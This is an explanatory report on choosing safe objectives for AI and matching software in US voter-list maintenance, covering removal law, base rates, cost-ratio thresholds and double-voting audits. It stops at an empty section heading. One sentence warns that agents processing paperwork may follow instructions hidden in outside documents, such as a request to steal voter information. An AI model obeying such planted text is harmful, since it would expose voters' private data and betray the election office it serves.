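# Specifying safe objectives for AI used in election administration

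## Voter lists, polling resources and official messages: what is automated

Election administration means maintaining the list of eligible voters, running polling places, and telling people when, where and how to vote. In the United States, state and local offices do most of this under a few federal laws, and they have long used computers for part of it. Software compares voter lists with other government records to flag people who may no longer be eligible, and it helps officials divide machines and staff among polling places. More recently, it has begun to draft public notices and answer voters' questions. In each of these jobs, someone has to tell the system what to aim for, and a badly chosen aim can keep an eligible person from voting. Specifying a safe objective means choosing that aim, and the limits around it, so that the likely mistakes do little harm and someone can undo them before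 election day.

Every state except North Dakota requires people to register before they vote in federal elections. The Congressional Research Service's *Voter Registration Records and List Maintenance for Federal Elections* describes how officials use the resulting voter lists to make poll books, which workers check when voters arrive, and to plan almost everything else in an election.

### From application to removal

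Under the National Voter Registration Act of 1993 (NVRA), an application for a driver's licence doubles as an application to register to vote. Motor vehicle offices supplied 37.7% of registration applications in 2023–2024 in the states the Act covers, more than any other source, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Role in Voter Registration*. A woman who moves to a new county and applies for a licence there signs the form under penalty of perjury, attesting that she is a citizen and meets the other requirements. The motor vehicle office then has ten days to send the form to election officials, or five if the registration deadline is close.

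State or local officials check each voter registration application. The Help America Vote Act of 2002 requires each state to keep a single computerised voter list and to collect a driver's licence number from each applicant or, failing that, the last four digits of a Social Security number. The state compares these details with motor vehicle records, or with Social Security records for people who have no licence. Deciding whether records in two databases belong to the same person is called matching. A computer makes the comparison, but a state or local official accepts or rejects the application and must notify the applicant of the decision.

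Her entry now falls under list maintenance, the routine removal of people who have died, moved or become ineligible. *Modernizing Voter List Maintenance* (Morse, Orey and Bautista, 2025) reports that only 2.6% of removals between 2022 and 2024 began with a voter's own request. Officials therefore rely on death certificates, criminal records, other states' lists and, in 38 states, the Postal Service's file of change-of-address requests. The work by Morse, Orey and Bautista was endorsed by 41 state and local election officials on a task force of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank.

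Suppose her name turns up in the postal file three years later with an address in another state. The software produces a flag, an output meaning that a voter may be ineligible. The flag doesn't yet remove her from the list, and it may be poor evidence. Postal requests carry no date of birth or Social Security number, one request can cover a whole household, and people who are away for only a few months file them too. The file also misses many real moves. Fewer than a quarter of the voters whom Orange County, California, identified as having left had told the Postal Service. Acting on every flag will lead to wrongful removals, which take eligible voters off the list or stop them from voting, while waiting for certainty will lead to missed ineligible registrations, which leave people on the list who have no right to be there.

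The registrar, the official who keeps the list for a county or city, makes the next decision. The registrar mails the woman a forwardable card with return postage paid, and the office usually marks her "inactive" in the meantime. She can still vote, though she may have to confirm her address first. If she writes back that she has left, the registrar can remove her at once. If she ignores the card and does not vote for long enough, the registrar may also remove her, and hardly anyone exercises judgement at that stage. The Act does not require an official to examine the flag before the card goes out, so the main check on a bad match is the voter, and that check works only if she opens her mail. An office that wants human review, in which a person examines a system's output and can reject it before it takes effect, has to add it.

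### Between a flag and a removal

Section 8 of the Act, in Title 52 of the U.S. Code, lists the permitted reasons for removing a name from the voter list. Programmes that maintain the lists must be uniform and nondiscriminatory, and no state may remove people merely because they have not voted. The Act binds 44 states and Washington, D.C. The other six states are exempt because, when Congress passed the Act, they either had no registration requirement or let people register at the polls.

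If a suspected mover does not confirm the move, the Act requires the state to keep the name on the list until the day after the second federal general election following the notice. The state may then remove the name only if the person has not voted in the meantime. Because these elections are held every two years, the wait ranges from about two years, if the notice is sent just before an election, to about four, if it is sent just after one.

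States must also finish any programme to "systematically remove" ineligible voters at least 90 days before a federal primary or general election. Congress wanted to give eligible people caught up by mistake time to correct the error, according to Michigan Public's *A federal law bans late voter roll purges* (2026). This quiet period began on 5 August for the November 2026 election.

| Reason for removal | What the Act requires first | Within 90 days of a federal election |
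|---|---|---|
| Voter's request | The request itself | Allowed |
| Death | No set notice or wait | Allowed |
| Criminal conviction or mental incapacity | Whatever state law provides | Allowed |
| Move out of the registrar's area | Written confirmation, or an unanswered card and no vote through two federal general elections | No systematic removals |
| Suspected noncitizenship | No set procedure | In dispute |

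The Act does not name noncitizenship as a reason for removal, and Morse and colleagues point out that the Act sets neither a standard of evidence nor any protection for people whom a state flags. Republican officials in Arizona and Ohio contend that the 90-day limit does not cover noncitizens at all, and that the states' removals are individualised, not systematic. On the first point, the United States (2026) likewise argued in an August brief that section 8 does not restrict the removal of people whom a state should never have listed. In 2025 a federal appeals panel rejected these arguments from Arizona, reasoning that the state's programme relied on comparisons between databases and not on information about the particular person. The Supreme Court agreed to review that ruling in *RNC v. Mi Familia Vota*, and News From The States' *US Supreme Court to weigh last-minute purges of suspected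 noncitizen voters* (2026) listed the question as still undecided on 4 December. The answer will matter for automation because an AI system that opened each voter's file and wrote a separate paragraph about it might look individualised while applying one criterion to thousands of people.

Others object that the Act is too slow. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complains that when the confirmation of a mailed registration comes back as undeliverable, officials must begin a process lasting up to two federal election cycles instead of cancelling the registration. Morse and colleagues make the more specific objection that officials must wait even when they have good evidence that a voter has moved, while people flagged as noncitizens may get very little protection. They would tie the length of the procedure to the quality of the evidence. That principle is sound, but applying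 it requires measuring how often a given kind of match is right. The present law avoids the need for this measurement by leaving outdated names on the list for years, on the judgement that removing an eligible voter is the worse error.

Under the U.S. Code's *Provisional voting and voting information requirements*, a voter whose name is missing from the list on election day may cast a provisional ballot if she declares that she is registered in the jurisdiction and eligible to vote. Officials keep the ballot separate until they have checked her claim. They must also tell her in writing how to find out, through a free phone line or website, whether they counted it and, if not, why. The Federal Judicial Center's *The Help America Vote Act* treats these ballots as a protection against erroneous purges.

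A provisional ballot protects a voter less than staying on the list does. Clerical errors can keep the ballot from counting, as Michigan Public notes, and officials who check it against the record that caused the removal may repeat the original mistake. Registering again on election day would help, but only 21 states and Washington, D.C., allow it.

### Polling resources and official messages

Officials also use the list for the second task, distributing machines, staff and polling places. They estimate turnout from the number of active voters, then decide how many ballots to print, how many workers to send and where to open voting sites. Errors in the list can therefore cause errors in distribution. For example, if a faulty match marks many people in one precinct as inactive, the office may also plan too few machines for them.

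Software can propose how to divide machines among polling sites or fill in the staff rota. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission, the federal agency that advises election officials, describes one example in its guide *AI in Action* (2026). An election office gave an AI tool a spreadsheet of poll workers' skills and preferences and asked it to assign shifts. The rota had to keep a balance between the parties and separate workers who could not get along. The first attempt needed correcting, and the Commission concluded that staff must state which conditions are requirements, such as the skills each site needs, and which are preferences, such as working close to home.

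Official messages include deadline reminders, polling-place notices, cards sent to voters who may have moved, and replies to voters who call or write. A wrong date in one of these can keep a person from voting even if the voter list is unchanged. In the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Bringing AI to the Ballot Box*, Georgetown researchers Ioannis Ziogas and Lia Merivaki distinguish tools that voters may never see from tools that the public uses directly. A clerk can correct a draft before it goes out, but not a chatbot's reply, which reaches the voter at once. Merivaki adds that people who expected to reach an official may trust the chatbot's answer less.

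### Rules, statistical models and language models

In election administration, "AI" covers quite different techniques, some of them old. *From Promise to Practice* (2026), published by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), notes that electoral authorities have long used pattern detection, ballot reading and biometric systems.

A fixed matching rule is a condition written by a person, for instance that two records belong to the same voter if the first name, last name and date of birth agree. It gives the same answer every time, and anyone can read it. A statistical model learns from past examples how much weight to give each detail, then scores how likely two records are to match. Someone still has to choose the score at which to flag a pair. A language model, the technique behind chatbots, takes in text and produces text. It can draft a notice or summarise a statute, and when developers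 connect it to other software as an "agent", it can also look up and change records.

Vendors already sell products that read registration forms or check voters' eligibility across sets of records. Most rely on traditional machine learning, though some use agents to process paperwork, according to CivAI's *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026* (2026). Unlike a matching rule, an agent may follow instructions hidden in a document from outside the office, such as instructions to steal voter information.

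Many of the documented failures in list maintenance came from simple rules. In 2024 Virginia's governor ordered daily removals of people who had been unable to verify their citizenship to the state's motor vehicle department. Michigan Public reports that the programme removed eligible voters. A more advanced AI system would still depend on the parts that failed. Someone would set its aim, feed it records that other agencies collected for other purposes, and rely on a clerk or a letter to catch the errors. A better model may be less likely to confuse two people with the same name, but it cannot detect from an outdated licence file that the holder has since become a citizen.

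The objective of such a system is what its designers or users want it to maximise or minimise, including any targets they set for the staff who work with it. A list-maintenance tool, for example, might have the objective of finding as many voters who have moved away as it can. Since the tool cannot observe a move directly, it uses a proxy, which is a measurable stand-in for what people want to know, such as the postal change-of-address record. A constraint is a condition the system must meet even when breaking it would advance the objective. The ban on systematic removals in the last 90 days before an election is a constraint because it applies even if a late purge would clear many outdated entries.

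Election software may lack constraints that the law imposes. Morse and colleagues report that a 2019 audit of Pennsylvania's voter database by the state's auditor general found no controls to prevent improper cancellations within 90 days of an election. Merivaki gives an example of an objective that looks sensible but also leaves out a legal constraint. An office could use AI to find voter records with missing information and write to those people to verify their citizenship. In her view, this would break federal law, and it could intimidate eligible voters, since data-entry errors are very common.

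### What election offices use now

Local election offices have adopted AI quickly, from a low base. In the *Local Election Officials Survey* (2026) by the Brennan Center, a liberal-leaning law and policy institute, 16% of officials surveyed in January and February 2026 said they used AI in their work, up from 5% in 2024. *Survey Finds Election Officials Remain Concerned About Safety, Lack of Government Support* (2026), the institute's write-up, reports that the 2026 share was twice that of 2025 and that the most common uses were social media posts, press releases and graphics. For comparison, MissionSquare Research Institute found that 46% of 2,000 state and local government employees used AI tools at work.

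The 16% figure is a rough guide to how much election offices automate. The survey invited 8,760 local officials, and 834 answered. The researchers weighted the answers by region and size of jurisdiction, but officials interested in the subject may still have been more likely to reply. The survey also left out state offices, which run much of the matching. Officials may not count a decades-old matching program as AI, or may not notice a new AI feature in familiar software. The ASU AI & Elections Clinic's *Learning Curve* describes Microsoft Office and Google Workspace "quietly adding" such features.

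More election officials are using AI, and more want advice about it. In the Brennan Center's survey, 46% of officials wanted government guidance on AI, up from 31% in 2024, and 19% had already heard from AI vendors. No federal law governs AI in elections. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), written after the midterms, reports that even officials who have the tools often lack the skills or time to use them well.

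The Election Assistance Commission's guide, published in March 2026, fills part of the gap. The Commission tells offices to begin with small, low-risk jobs such as internal emails, draft posts and meeting transcripts, and to avoid starting with legal determinations or mission-critical processes. It says a person should review every output, and staff should record how they use AI and never put individual voter registration information into an AI tool. Even low-risk jobs sometimes went wrong. One transcription tool inserted inappropriate words that nobody in the meeting had spoken. For outputs that are hard to check, the Commission recommends first testing the method on questions whose answers the office already knows, as one office did when forecasting turnout.

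Deciding that someone may no longer vote is a legal determination on any ordinary reading, so under this advice no office should start using AI there. But none of the guide's case studies deals with voter lists. An office considering a vendor's eligibility checker will find a firm instruction in the guide to have someone review the results, but very little on how to tell whether that person is catching the mistakes.

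## The arithmetic of wrongful removals

An office that asks a person to check every flag needs to estimate roughly how many flags will be wrong. That depends on the software's error rate and, often more, on how few people are ineligible.

In an invented example, a state has 2,000,000 registration records, 50 of which belong to people with no right to be on the list. Software flags 45 of those 50, or 90%. It also wrongly flags 0.01% of eligible voters, which is about 200 people. Only 45 of the 245 flags are correct, so precision, the share of flagged voters who are really ineligible, is about 18%.

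The low precision comes from the base rate, the share of all records checked that are really ineligible, which here is one in 40,000. If b is the base rate, c the share of ineligible people the software catches and f the share of eligible people it flags, then:

precision = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

Catching all 50 ineligible people would raise precision only to 20%, while cutting the false flags to one in 100,000 would raise it to 69%. Precision depends just as much on the kind of ineligibility the software looks for. If 5% of the people on the list had moved away, the same software, with the same error rates, would flag movers correctly 90,000 times and wrongly 190 times. A program that works well for finding movers could therefore badly mislead an office that uses it to look for noncitizens.

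Survey researchers have run into this problem with citizenship. In *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner imagine a survey of 20,000 people, 500 of them noncitizens, in which one citizen in 1,000 ticks the wrong citizenship box. About 19 citizens would then be recorded as noncitizens. If 70% of citizens vote, about 13 of those 19 would have voted, and the survey would appear to show noncitizens voting even if none had. They argue that something like this happened in a real election survey, where 20 people who called themselves citizens in 2010 called themselves noncitizens in 2012. None of the 85 who answered "noncitizen" both times had a confirmed vote in 2010. The researchers whose estimate of noncitizen voting they were criticising have defended it, but the arithmetic in the example does not depend on that estimate.

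An average error rate can also hide who bears the errors. If outdated licence files made all 200 wrong flags fall on 100,000 naturalised citizens, that group's error rate would be one in 500. In the League of Women Voters' *Federal Judge Rejects Broad Bid to Toss VACIR Voting Rights Case*, Hani Mirza of the Advancement Project, a civil rights group suing Virginia, alleges that the state's programme removed a disproportionate number of new citizens and people of colour.

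### Why accuracy is a bad objective

Vendors like to advertise accuracy, the share of all records that a system classifies correctly. A system that never flags anyone misclassifies 50 records in the example and gets the other 1,999,950 right, so its accuracy is 99.9975%. The software that finds 45 of the 50 makes 205 mistakes, so its accuracy is lower, at about 99.99%. An office that judged by accuracy alone would therefore choose not to use the software.

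Developers encounter this problem in practice. Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) describes a standard learning method that, when one group is rare, often produces a single rule placing everyone in the common group. Elkan calls this result useless if missing a rare case is a serious error.

Leaving all 245 people on the list may be wiser than removing them, so a system built for accuracy can take the right action here. But accuracy is still a bad objective, because it treats every error as equally serious. If 100 voters each had a 60% chance of being ineligible, the system would remove them all, taking about 40 eligible voters off the list to catch about 60 ineligible ones. Aiming to catch as many ineligible registrations as possible is no better, since a system could do that by flagging all 2,000,000 people.

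### A threshold for removal

An office can do better by deciding how bad each error is. Let R be the harm from a wrongful removal and M the harm from a missed ineligible registration, counting harm to both voters and the election, in any common unit. Let p be the probability that a particular voter is ineligible, given everything the office knows.

If the office removes the voter, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)R. If it keeps the voter, the expected cost is pM. Removal is the cheaper choice when (1 − p)R is less than pM, which rearranges to:

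p > R / (R + M)

The threshold for removal depends only on the ratio of R to M, so nobody has to put a price on a vote. This error cost ratio is the number of missed ineligible registrations that someone judges as bad as one wrongful removal. If R is 100 and M is 10, the ratio is 10, and the office should remove a voter only if the probability that the registration is ineligible is above about 91%.

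| R compared with M | Remove only above | Break-even number of wrong flags beside 45 right ones |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as bad | 9% | 450 |
| Equally bad | 50% | 45 |
| 10 times as bad | 91% | 4.5 |
| 100 times as bad | 99% | 0.45 |

Courts make a similar choice when they set a standard of proof. In a 1970 Supreme Court case about a juvenile accused of stealing $112, Justice Harlan wrote that the choice of standard reflects an assessment of the "comparative social costs" of factual mistakes. The trial judge had thought the theft more likely than not, but had not been convinced beyond a reasonable doubt. The "more likely than not" standard corresponds to the 50% row of the table and makes sense only when the two errors are about equally bad.

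With 200 wrong flags and 45 right ones, removing all 245 people is worthwhile only for someone who thinks a missed ineligible registration is more than 4.4 times as bad as a wrongful removal. But the rule applies to each voter's own probability of being ineligible, and 18% is only the average. If 30 of the flags rest on two independent records and 29 of those are right, those 30 voters each have about a 97% chance of being ineligible, while the other 215 each have about a 7% chance. An office that treats all 245 alike ignores this difference.

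The costs also need a common baseline. Elkan warns against measuring a forgone benefit from one baseline and a loss from another. If an office counts a benefit of 10 for removing an ineligible person and also a cost of 10 for missing one, it counts the same thing twice, and its threshold falls from 91% to 83% even though its priorities haven't changed.

A harder problem is that the software's probability may be wrong. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) points out that fixed cost thresholds fail to guarantee error rates when a model is overconfident. Developers can cause this overconfidence by training on a sample in which they have made the rare group artificially common. Suppose a model trained on a file where half the people were ineligible gives a voter a 95% chance of being ineligible. Those odds of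 19 to 1 are right only in an evenly split population. In the example state, eligible people outnumber ineligible ones by 39,999 to 1, so the right odds are 19 to 39,999, a probability of about 0.05%. Elkan proved a general correction for this, which assumes that eligible people look the same in both populations and so do ineligible people. An election office that buys a score without knowing the training mix can't apply the correction, and a 91% threshold on such a score offers voters almost no protection.

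### Asking the voter

Besides keeping or removing a voter, an office can write to them. In decision theory this is a "reject option", a third action for doubtful cases that has its own cost. According to *MOBA* (2019), a paper on classifiers that can decline to decide, Chow added this option to the classical theory.

R stays at 100 and M at 10. An enquiry carries a loss of 1 for postage, staff time and the voter's trouble, and we assume for now that it is always accurate. The expected loss is then 10p for keeping a voter, 100(1 − p) for removing them, and 1 for asking, whatever p is. The office should keep the voter when p is below 10%, remove them when it is above 99%, and ask in between.

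The 91% threshold no longer applies once asking is an option. At 95%, removing is still better than keeping, with an expected cost of 5 against 9.5, but asking is better than both because it costs only 1. For the 245 flagged voters, removing everyone costs 20,000, keeping everyone costs 450 and asking everyone costs 245. An enquiry would have to cost more than about 9 on this scale before asking was never the best choice.

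A letter therefore looks like an easy solution, and many list-maintenance programmes rely on one, but sending one does not always establish the truth.

### When silence counts as proof

Anthony Nel was born in South Africa and became a US citizen as a teenager, when his parents naturalised. Texas ran its voter list through SAVE, a federal service for checking immigration and citizenship status, which flagged him and more than 2,700 others. He lost his registration because he did not respond in time to a letter telling him to prove his citizenship at the county election office, according to OPB's *Federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* (2026).

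Suppose 30% of eligible voters do not reply, and the office removes everyone who doesn't. The loss from asking an ineligible person is still 1. The expected loss from asking an eligible person is 1 plus a 30% chance of a wrongful removal, which comes to 31. For a voter with an 18% probability of being ineligible, the expected loss is about 25 from an enquiry and about 2 from leaving the voter alone. Of the 200 eligible people in the example who receive a letter, 60 lose their registration.

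*A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) gives formulas for the boundaries of a three-action rule when asking does more harm to one group than to the other. Here, that difference shrinks the range in which the office should ask from 10–99% to about 78–99%, and everyone below that range is better left alone. A non-reply rate below 30% can also make asking the worse choice. At 18%, asking becomes worse than doing nothing once slightly more than 1% of eligible voters fail to reply, so three unanswered letters among the 200 would be enough.

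Silence is some evidence of ineligibility, since a person who has no right to vote has little reason to write back. In the most favourable case for the rule, all 45 ineligible people stay silent. The silent group then contains those 45 and 60 eligible voters, so silence raises the probability of ineligibility from 18% to 43%. To reach 91%, the office would need all but about 2% of eligible voters to reply.

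If the office instead keeps anyone who does not answer, an enquiry wastes at most its own cost of 1. Some ineligible people will stay on the list by ignoring the letter, and if more than about 46% of them do so, the office would have done slightly better not to write. That loss is small compared with the 60 wrongful removals under the other rule. So whether an enquiry is safe depends mostly on what the office does when nobody replies, which is missing from a description of the system as one that "only sends letters".

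### The dispute over the cost ratio

The 10-to-1 ratio in these examples is an assumption that many people would reject, mainly on the grounds that an unlawful vote cancels a lawful one. Von Spakovsky and Blair (2020), in *The Double Voting Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, quote Iowa's secretary of state, Paul Pate: "One fraudulent vote is too many. It nullifies a legally cast vote." They add that between 2013 and 2017 Ohio had 56 tied elections and 86 decided by a single vote. The Federalist's *Media Lies About 'Infinitesimally Rare' Noncitizen Voting* (2026) asks how many disenfranchised citizens would be acceptable.

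The argument has some legal support. In June 2025 a federal appeals court let seven voters challenge a District of Columbia law that allowed noncitizens to vote in local elections. Judge Randolph (2025) wrote in *Hall v. District of Columbia Board of Elections* that adding voters reduces the power of each citizen's vote "logically and mathematically". But the court decided only that the voters could sue, and the case concerned a law that openly enlarged the electorate rather than an error on a voter list.

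Taken on its own terms, though, the cancelling argument leads to a ratio of about 1, because an unlawful vote and a lawful vote that someone was stopped from casting can each shift the margin between two candidates by one. The Maine Wire (2026) quotes a January opinion by Chief Justice John Roberts, which says that the counting of unlawful votes "or discarding of lawful ones" erodes public confidence. Weighting the two errors equally gives a threshold of 50%, and the 245 flags at 18% fall well short of it. The question of how many disenfranchised citizens would be acceptable also applies to people whom officials remove by mistake.

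Opponents reply that an unlawful vote in a count of a million makes every lawful vote weigh very slightly less, while a wrongly removed voter loses a whole vote. *Hypothetical Vote Dilution Claims and State Constitutions*, from the State Democracy Research Initiative at the University of Wisconsin Law School, argues that such dilution affects all voters equally, unlike gerrymandering or unequal districts, which weaken some voters relative to others. It acknowledges that a few lower courts have accepted the dilution theory, including one in Wisconsin that vacated its own decision a month later. Whether one total loss is worse than a million tiny ones that add up to a vote is a moral question. Most people who think of voting as an individual right will say the total loss is worse, which pushes the ratio above 1.

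The most familiar reply is that voter fraud is rare, but this point is often misapplied. The Initiative cites a study that found about 31 credible incidents of voter fraud among more than a billion ballots between 2000 and 2014. The Federalist objects that such counts depend on investigations and prosecutions, so they are weak evidence about cases nobody pursues. By the outlet's count, Fairfax County, Virginia, referred hundreds of suspected noncitizens to prosecutors over about a year and a half. None of the referrals led to a prosecution, and the county's electoral board dropped the policy in February 2026.

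The objection weakens confident claims about how often fraud occurs, but it does much less to justify removals. Rarity doesn't make any single unlawful vote less harmful, so it has no bearing on M. It affects the base rate, and therefore the probability that a given flag is right. In the example, there would have to be some 2,200 ineligible registrations instead of 50, about 44 times as many, before the flags as a group reached the 91% threshold. An office that doesn't know the base rate can't know the precision of its flags, so it should check a sample of them before acting on the rest.

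The chance that a registration is ever used affects M, since an ineligible entry does little direct harm if nobody votes with it. In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court rejected a suit over Arizona's voter list on similar grounds. News From The States reports that the plaintiffs had argued that ineligible people on the rolls "might vote in the future", and that the court found they had no standing to sue. The Daily Signal's *9th Circuit Shuns 'Hypothetical' Voter Rolls Complaint in Election Hot Spot* notes that all three judges were Republican appointees.

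Figures from those who worry most about unlawful voting help estimate this discount. The Federalist reports that 138 of 597 suspected noncitizens in Ohio (23%) appeared to have voted, and that 399 of 1,973 records marked for removal in Virginia (20%) had a vote on file. In Illinois, von Spakovsky and Blair count 16 voters in 2018 among 574 noncitizens whom the state had registered by mistake (3%). The share is far smaller for duplicate registrations. Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) found in *One Person, One Vote* that fewer than 10 of about 26,000 known duplicates were used to vote twice in 2012. They estimated that one rule for deleting duplicates could impede about 300 legitimate votes for each double vote prevented.

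Eligible people don't always vote either, so the harm of a wrongful removal should be discounted too. Suppose an unlawful vote and a blocked lawful vote are equally bad, at 100 each, and 70% of wrongly removed people would have voted. R is then 70. If 20% of ineligible registrations lead to a vote, M is 20 and the threshold is 78%. The threshold is 96% at the Illinois rate and above 99.9% for duplicates. Using one ratio for all list maintenance would therefore be a mistake, even for someone who fully accepts the cancelling argument.

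The Ohio and Virginia percentages may also be too high, for the reason Ansolabehere and colleagues give. Citizens whom officials mistake for noncitizens vote at the same rate as other citizens. If a third of Ohio's 597 were really citizens and 70% of them had voted, they would account for all 138 voters. There is no evidence here that this happened, but a list of suspected noncitizens cannot rule it out.

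Both leaving an ineligible person on the list and removing an eligible voter can do irreversible harm. Officials can delete an unused registration next year, and they can prosecute someone who votes unlawfully, but they cannot take that person's secret ballot out of the count. They can restore a wrongly removed voter in time if the voter notices before the election, but afterward they can restore only the registration, not the lost vote. Most ineligible registrations are never used to vote, whereas most eligible voters who are still off the list on election day permanently lose the chance to vote in that election.

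Public opinion gives only rough guidance on the ratio. In a 2018 experiment, Pew Research Center's *Elections in America*, 58% of respondents said it would be a major problem if one eligible person in an election of a million voters could not vote, and 41% said the same about one ineligible person voting. The figures were 63% and 29% among Democrats, but the order was reversed among Republicans, at 52% and 57%. In a more recent poll, PBS's *Americans are increasingly worried about voting, new poll shows*, nearly six in ten people put access first, and 41% put keeping out ineligible voters first. When people don't have to choose, most want both. In Pew's *How confident are Americans in the midterm elections' fairness and accuracy?* (2026), 90% said it was important that no eligible voter is prevented from voting, and 85% said it was important that no ineligible person is permitted to vote.

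These percentages show how many people call each problem major, but they don't measure how much worse people think one is than the other. It is also unclear how settled these views are. In surveys of 14,700 people, Huber, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Disagreements About Threats to Electoral Integrity*, found that Republicans rated fraudulent votes as more serious than Democrats did, while Democrats rated eligible people being unable to vote as more serious than Republicans did. Doherty, Dowling and colleagues (2025), in *Partisanship and Voting Rule Trade-offs*, asked people to choose between a system with no ineligible votes but lower turnout and one with full turnout but some ineligible votes. They concluded that cues from party leaders explained the gap between the parties more than different priorities did.

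Software cannot settle this disagreement, but any threshold it uses implies a position on it. A vendor that ships a matching tool with a 50% cut-off treats the two errors as equally bad, whether or not anyone at the company thought about it. Refusing to choose a number does not avoid the problem. If "one fraudulent vote is too many" meant that M was infinite, officials would have to remove everyone they had the slightest doubt about. If R were infinite, they could not remove anyone unless they were certain.

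### How election day changes the costs

The ratio R also depends on how close the election is. A year before, a wrongly removed voter has time to find out and register again. If 80% manage it, R falls from 100 to 20. In the final week, almost nobody outside the states with election-day registration can re-register, so R stays near 100.

M also rises, which is the best argument for late removals. Routine checks may still catch an ineligible registration missed in January, but one missed in late October could be used to vote within days. Even if M doubles from 5 to 10 as those checks run out, the threshold for removal still rises from 80% a year ahead to 91% in the last week, because the voter's chance to correct a mistake shrinks faster than the office's.

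Letters also become riskier when voters have less time to reply. If 30% of eligible voters fail to reply within two months, perhaps 70% will fail to reply within a week. Sending a letter at 18% and then removing the voter if no reply comes would have an expected loss of about 58, more than double the earlier figure, while keeping the voter would still have an expected loss of about 2.

The federal 90-day ban on systematic removals fits this pattern, but it applies however strong the evidence is. If a reliable record makes a particular person 99.5% likely to be ineligible, removal may have the lowest expected harm of the three actions, even with R at 100. But the 99.5% has to be accurate for that person, who has almost no time to prove it wrong in the last week before an election.

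## Statistical audits of voter-list matching

The error rates in the examples above are invented. Real ones are hard to get because an election office seldom learns which of its flags were wrong. But a few research teams have used voting records to check the software's conclusions afterwards. Most of their audits concern conclusions that two registrations belong to one person or that a voter has moved.

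### How software matches records

The simplest method, an exact rule, links two records only if every chosen detail agrees, so it does not link "O'Neil" with "ONeil". A looser rule counts how many letters someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one name into the other, and accepts small differences. Rules like these are the most common methods in practice, but they attach no level of confidence to a match, as *(Almost) all of entity resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2022) points out.

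Any matching method can make a false match, which joins the records of two different people, or a missed match, which fails to join two records of the same person. When an election office searches for duplicate registrations, a false match can remove an eligible voter from the list. When it checks a new application against licence records, a missed match can keep an eligible applicant off the list. A stricter matching rule therefore reduces wrongful removals but keeps more eligible applicants off the list.

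Probabilistic linkage, which Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out in 1969, weighs each detail by how much it reveals. The analyst estimates how often a detail agrees when two records belong to the same person, and how often it agrees when they don't. The ratio of the two is the weight of the evidence. These figures are made up:

| Detail that agrees | Same person | Different people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
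| Last name | 95% | 0.1% | 950 |
| First name | 90% | 0.5% | 180 |
| Full birthdate | 98% | 0.005% | 19,600 |

If the details are independent, the ratios multiply to about 3.4 billion. The office then sets two cut-offs. The software links pairs that score above the upper one, rejects pairs below the lower one and sends the rest to a clerk.

Even a pair of records with a score of 3.4 billion can still be an unlikely match if few people are on both lists. Two states with 5 million registrations each have 25 trillion possible pairs. If 50,000 people are on both lists, one pair in 500 million is a true match, and the score gives a probability of about 87%. If only 500 people are on both lists, the same score gives about 6%. This is the base-rate problem again, and it matters particularly for voter fraud. Goel and colleagues note that other researchers count voter records as a match at probabilities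 between 0.75 and 0.95, but Goel and colleagues estimate a probability below 0.05 that the same person cast two votes recorded under the same name and birthdate.

Comparing 25 trillion pairs also takes too long, so the software usually sorts records into groups, for instance by birth year, and compares only within each group. If a clerk mistypes a birth year, two records for the same person can land in different groups and never be compared, however good the scoring is.

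### Coincidences of name and birthdate

In a large population, strangers often share a first name, a last name and a full date of birth. Among 1,000 people with the same name, there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs. If their births are spread evenly over 60 years, or about 21,915 dates, the expected number of pairs who share a full birthdate by chance is 499,500 / 21,915, or about 23.

The number of coincidences grows roughly with the square of the number of people, so 2,000 people with that name would produce about 91 such pairs. If parents chose the name during only 20 of those years, the original 1,000 people would produce about 68 pairs. Names are also linked to particular times of year. Goel and colleagues found that voters called June tend to have been born in June, and that voters called Josefina were born unusually often on 19 March, the name day. A matcher that treats first name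 and birthdate as independent accounts for neither pattern.

The Brennan Center says that tools relying heavily on names flag minority voters disproportionately. One reason to expect this is that any group whose members share relatively few surnames will contain more people whose names match by chance.

### How many people vote twice

Goel and colleagues used the birthdate problem to estimate double voting in the 2012 presidential election. In a commercial national file of 126 million vote records, about three million pairs matched on first name, last name and birthdate. They asked how many of those pairs would be expected by chance.

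For each combination of first name, last name and birth year, let m be the number of pairs with the same birthday, C the number of all possible pairs and q the chance that two different people in the group share a birthday. If k people voted twice, the file should contain those k pairs plus a fraction q of the other C − k. Solving for k gives:

k = (m − Cq) / (1 − q)

They estimated q from the birthdays of people with each first name, adjusted for the day of the week, since fewer babies are born at weekends. They also dropped doubtful data. An improbable 14% of the vote records listed a birthday on the first of a month, which officials sometimes enter when they don't know the date. Seven states had many pairs of records with the same name, birthdate and address, probably because clerks had given fathers and sons the same birthdate.

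That left 104 million records and 763,133 matching pairs. By the model's estimate, all but 21,724 of the pairs (about 97%) were coincidences. Scaled up to the whole electorate, the estimate was 33,346 double votes, about one for every 4,000 voters. An earlier method that did not account for changes in the popularity of names gave about 200,000 on the same cleaned data, nearly ten times the new model's estimate for that data.

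Even the lower estimate depends on the file being right about who voted, and the file is often wrong. In 2016 a television station reported that Charles Jeter, a North Carolina state representative, had voted in two states in 2004. His mother had mistakenly signed the South Carolina poll book on the line for his old registration, which made it look as if he had committed a crime.

To see how common such errors are, the researchers compared Philadelphia's 2010 paper poll books with the electronic file in 47 randomly chosen precincts. The file recorded votes for about 1% of the registrations that the poll books showed as unused. At that error rate, the national estimate falls to about 10,000 double votes, or one in 13,000. At 1.3%, clerical errors would explain nearly all the apparent double votes. Philadelphia is only one city, and the audit could not detect mistakes in the poll books, like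 the one in Jeter's case. The estimate of one in 4,000 is therefore best treated as an upper limit, and the true rate could be close to zero.

### The Interstate Crosscheck Program

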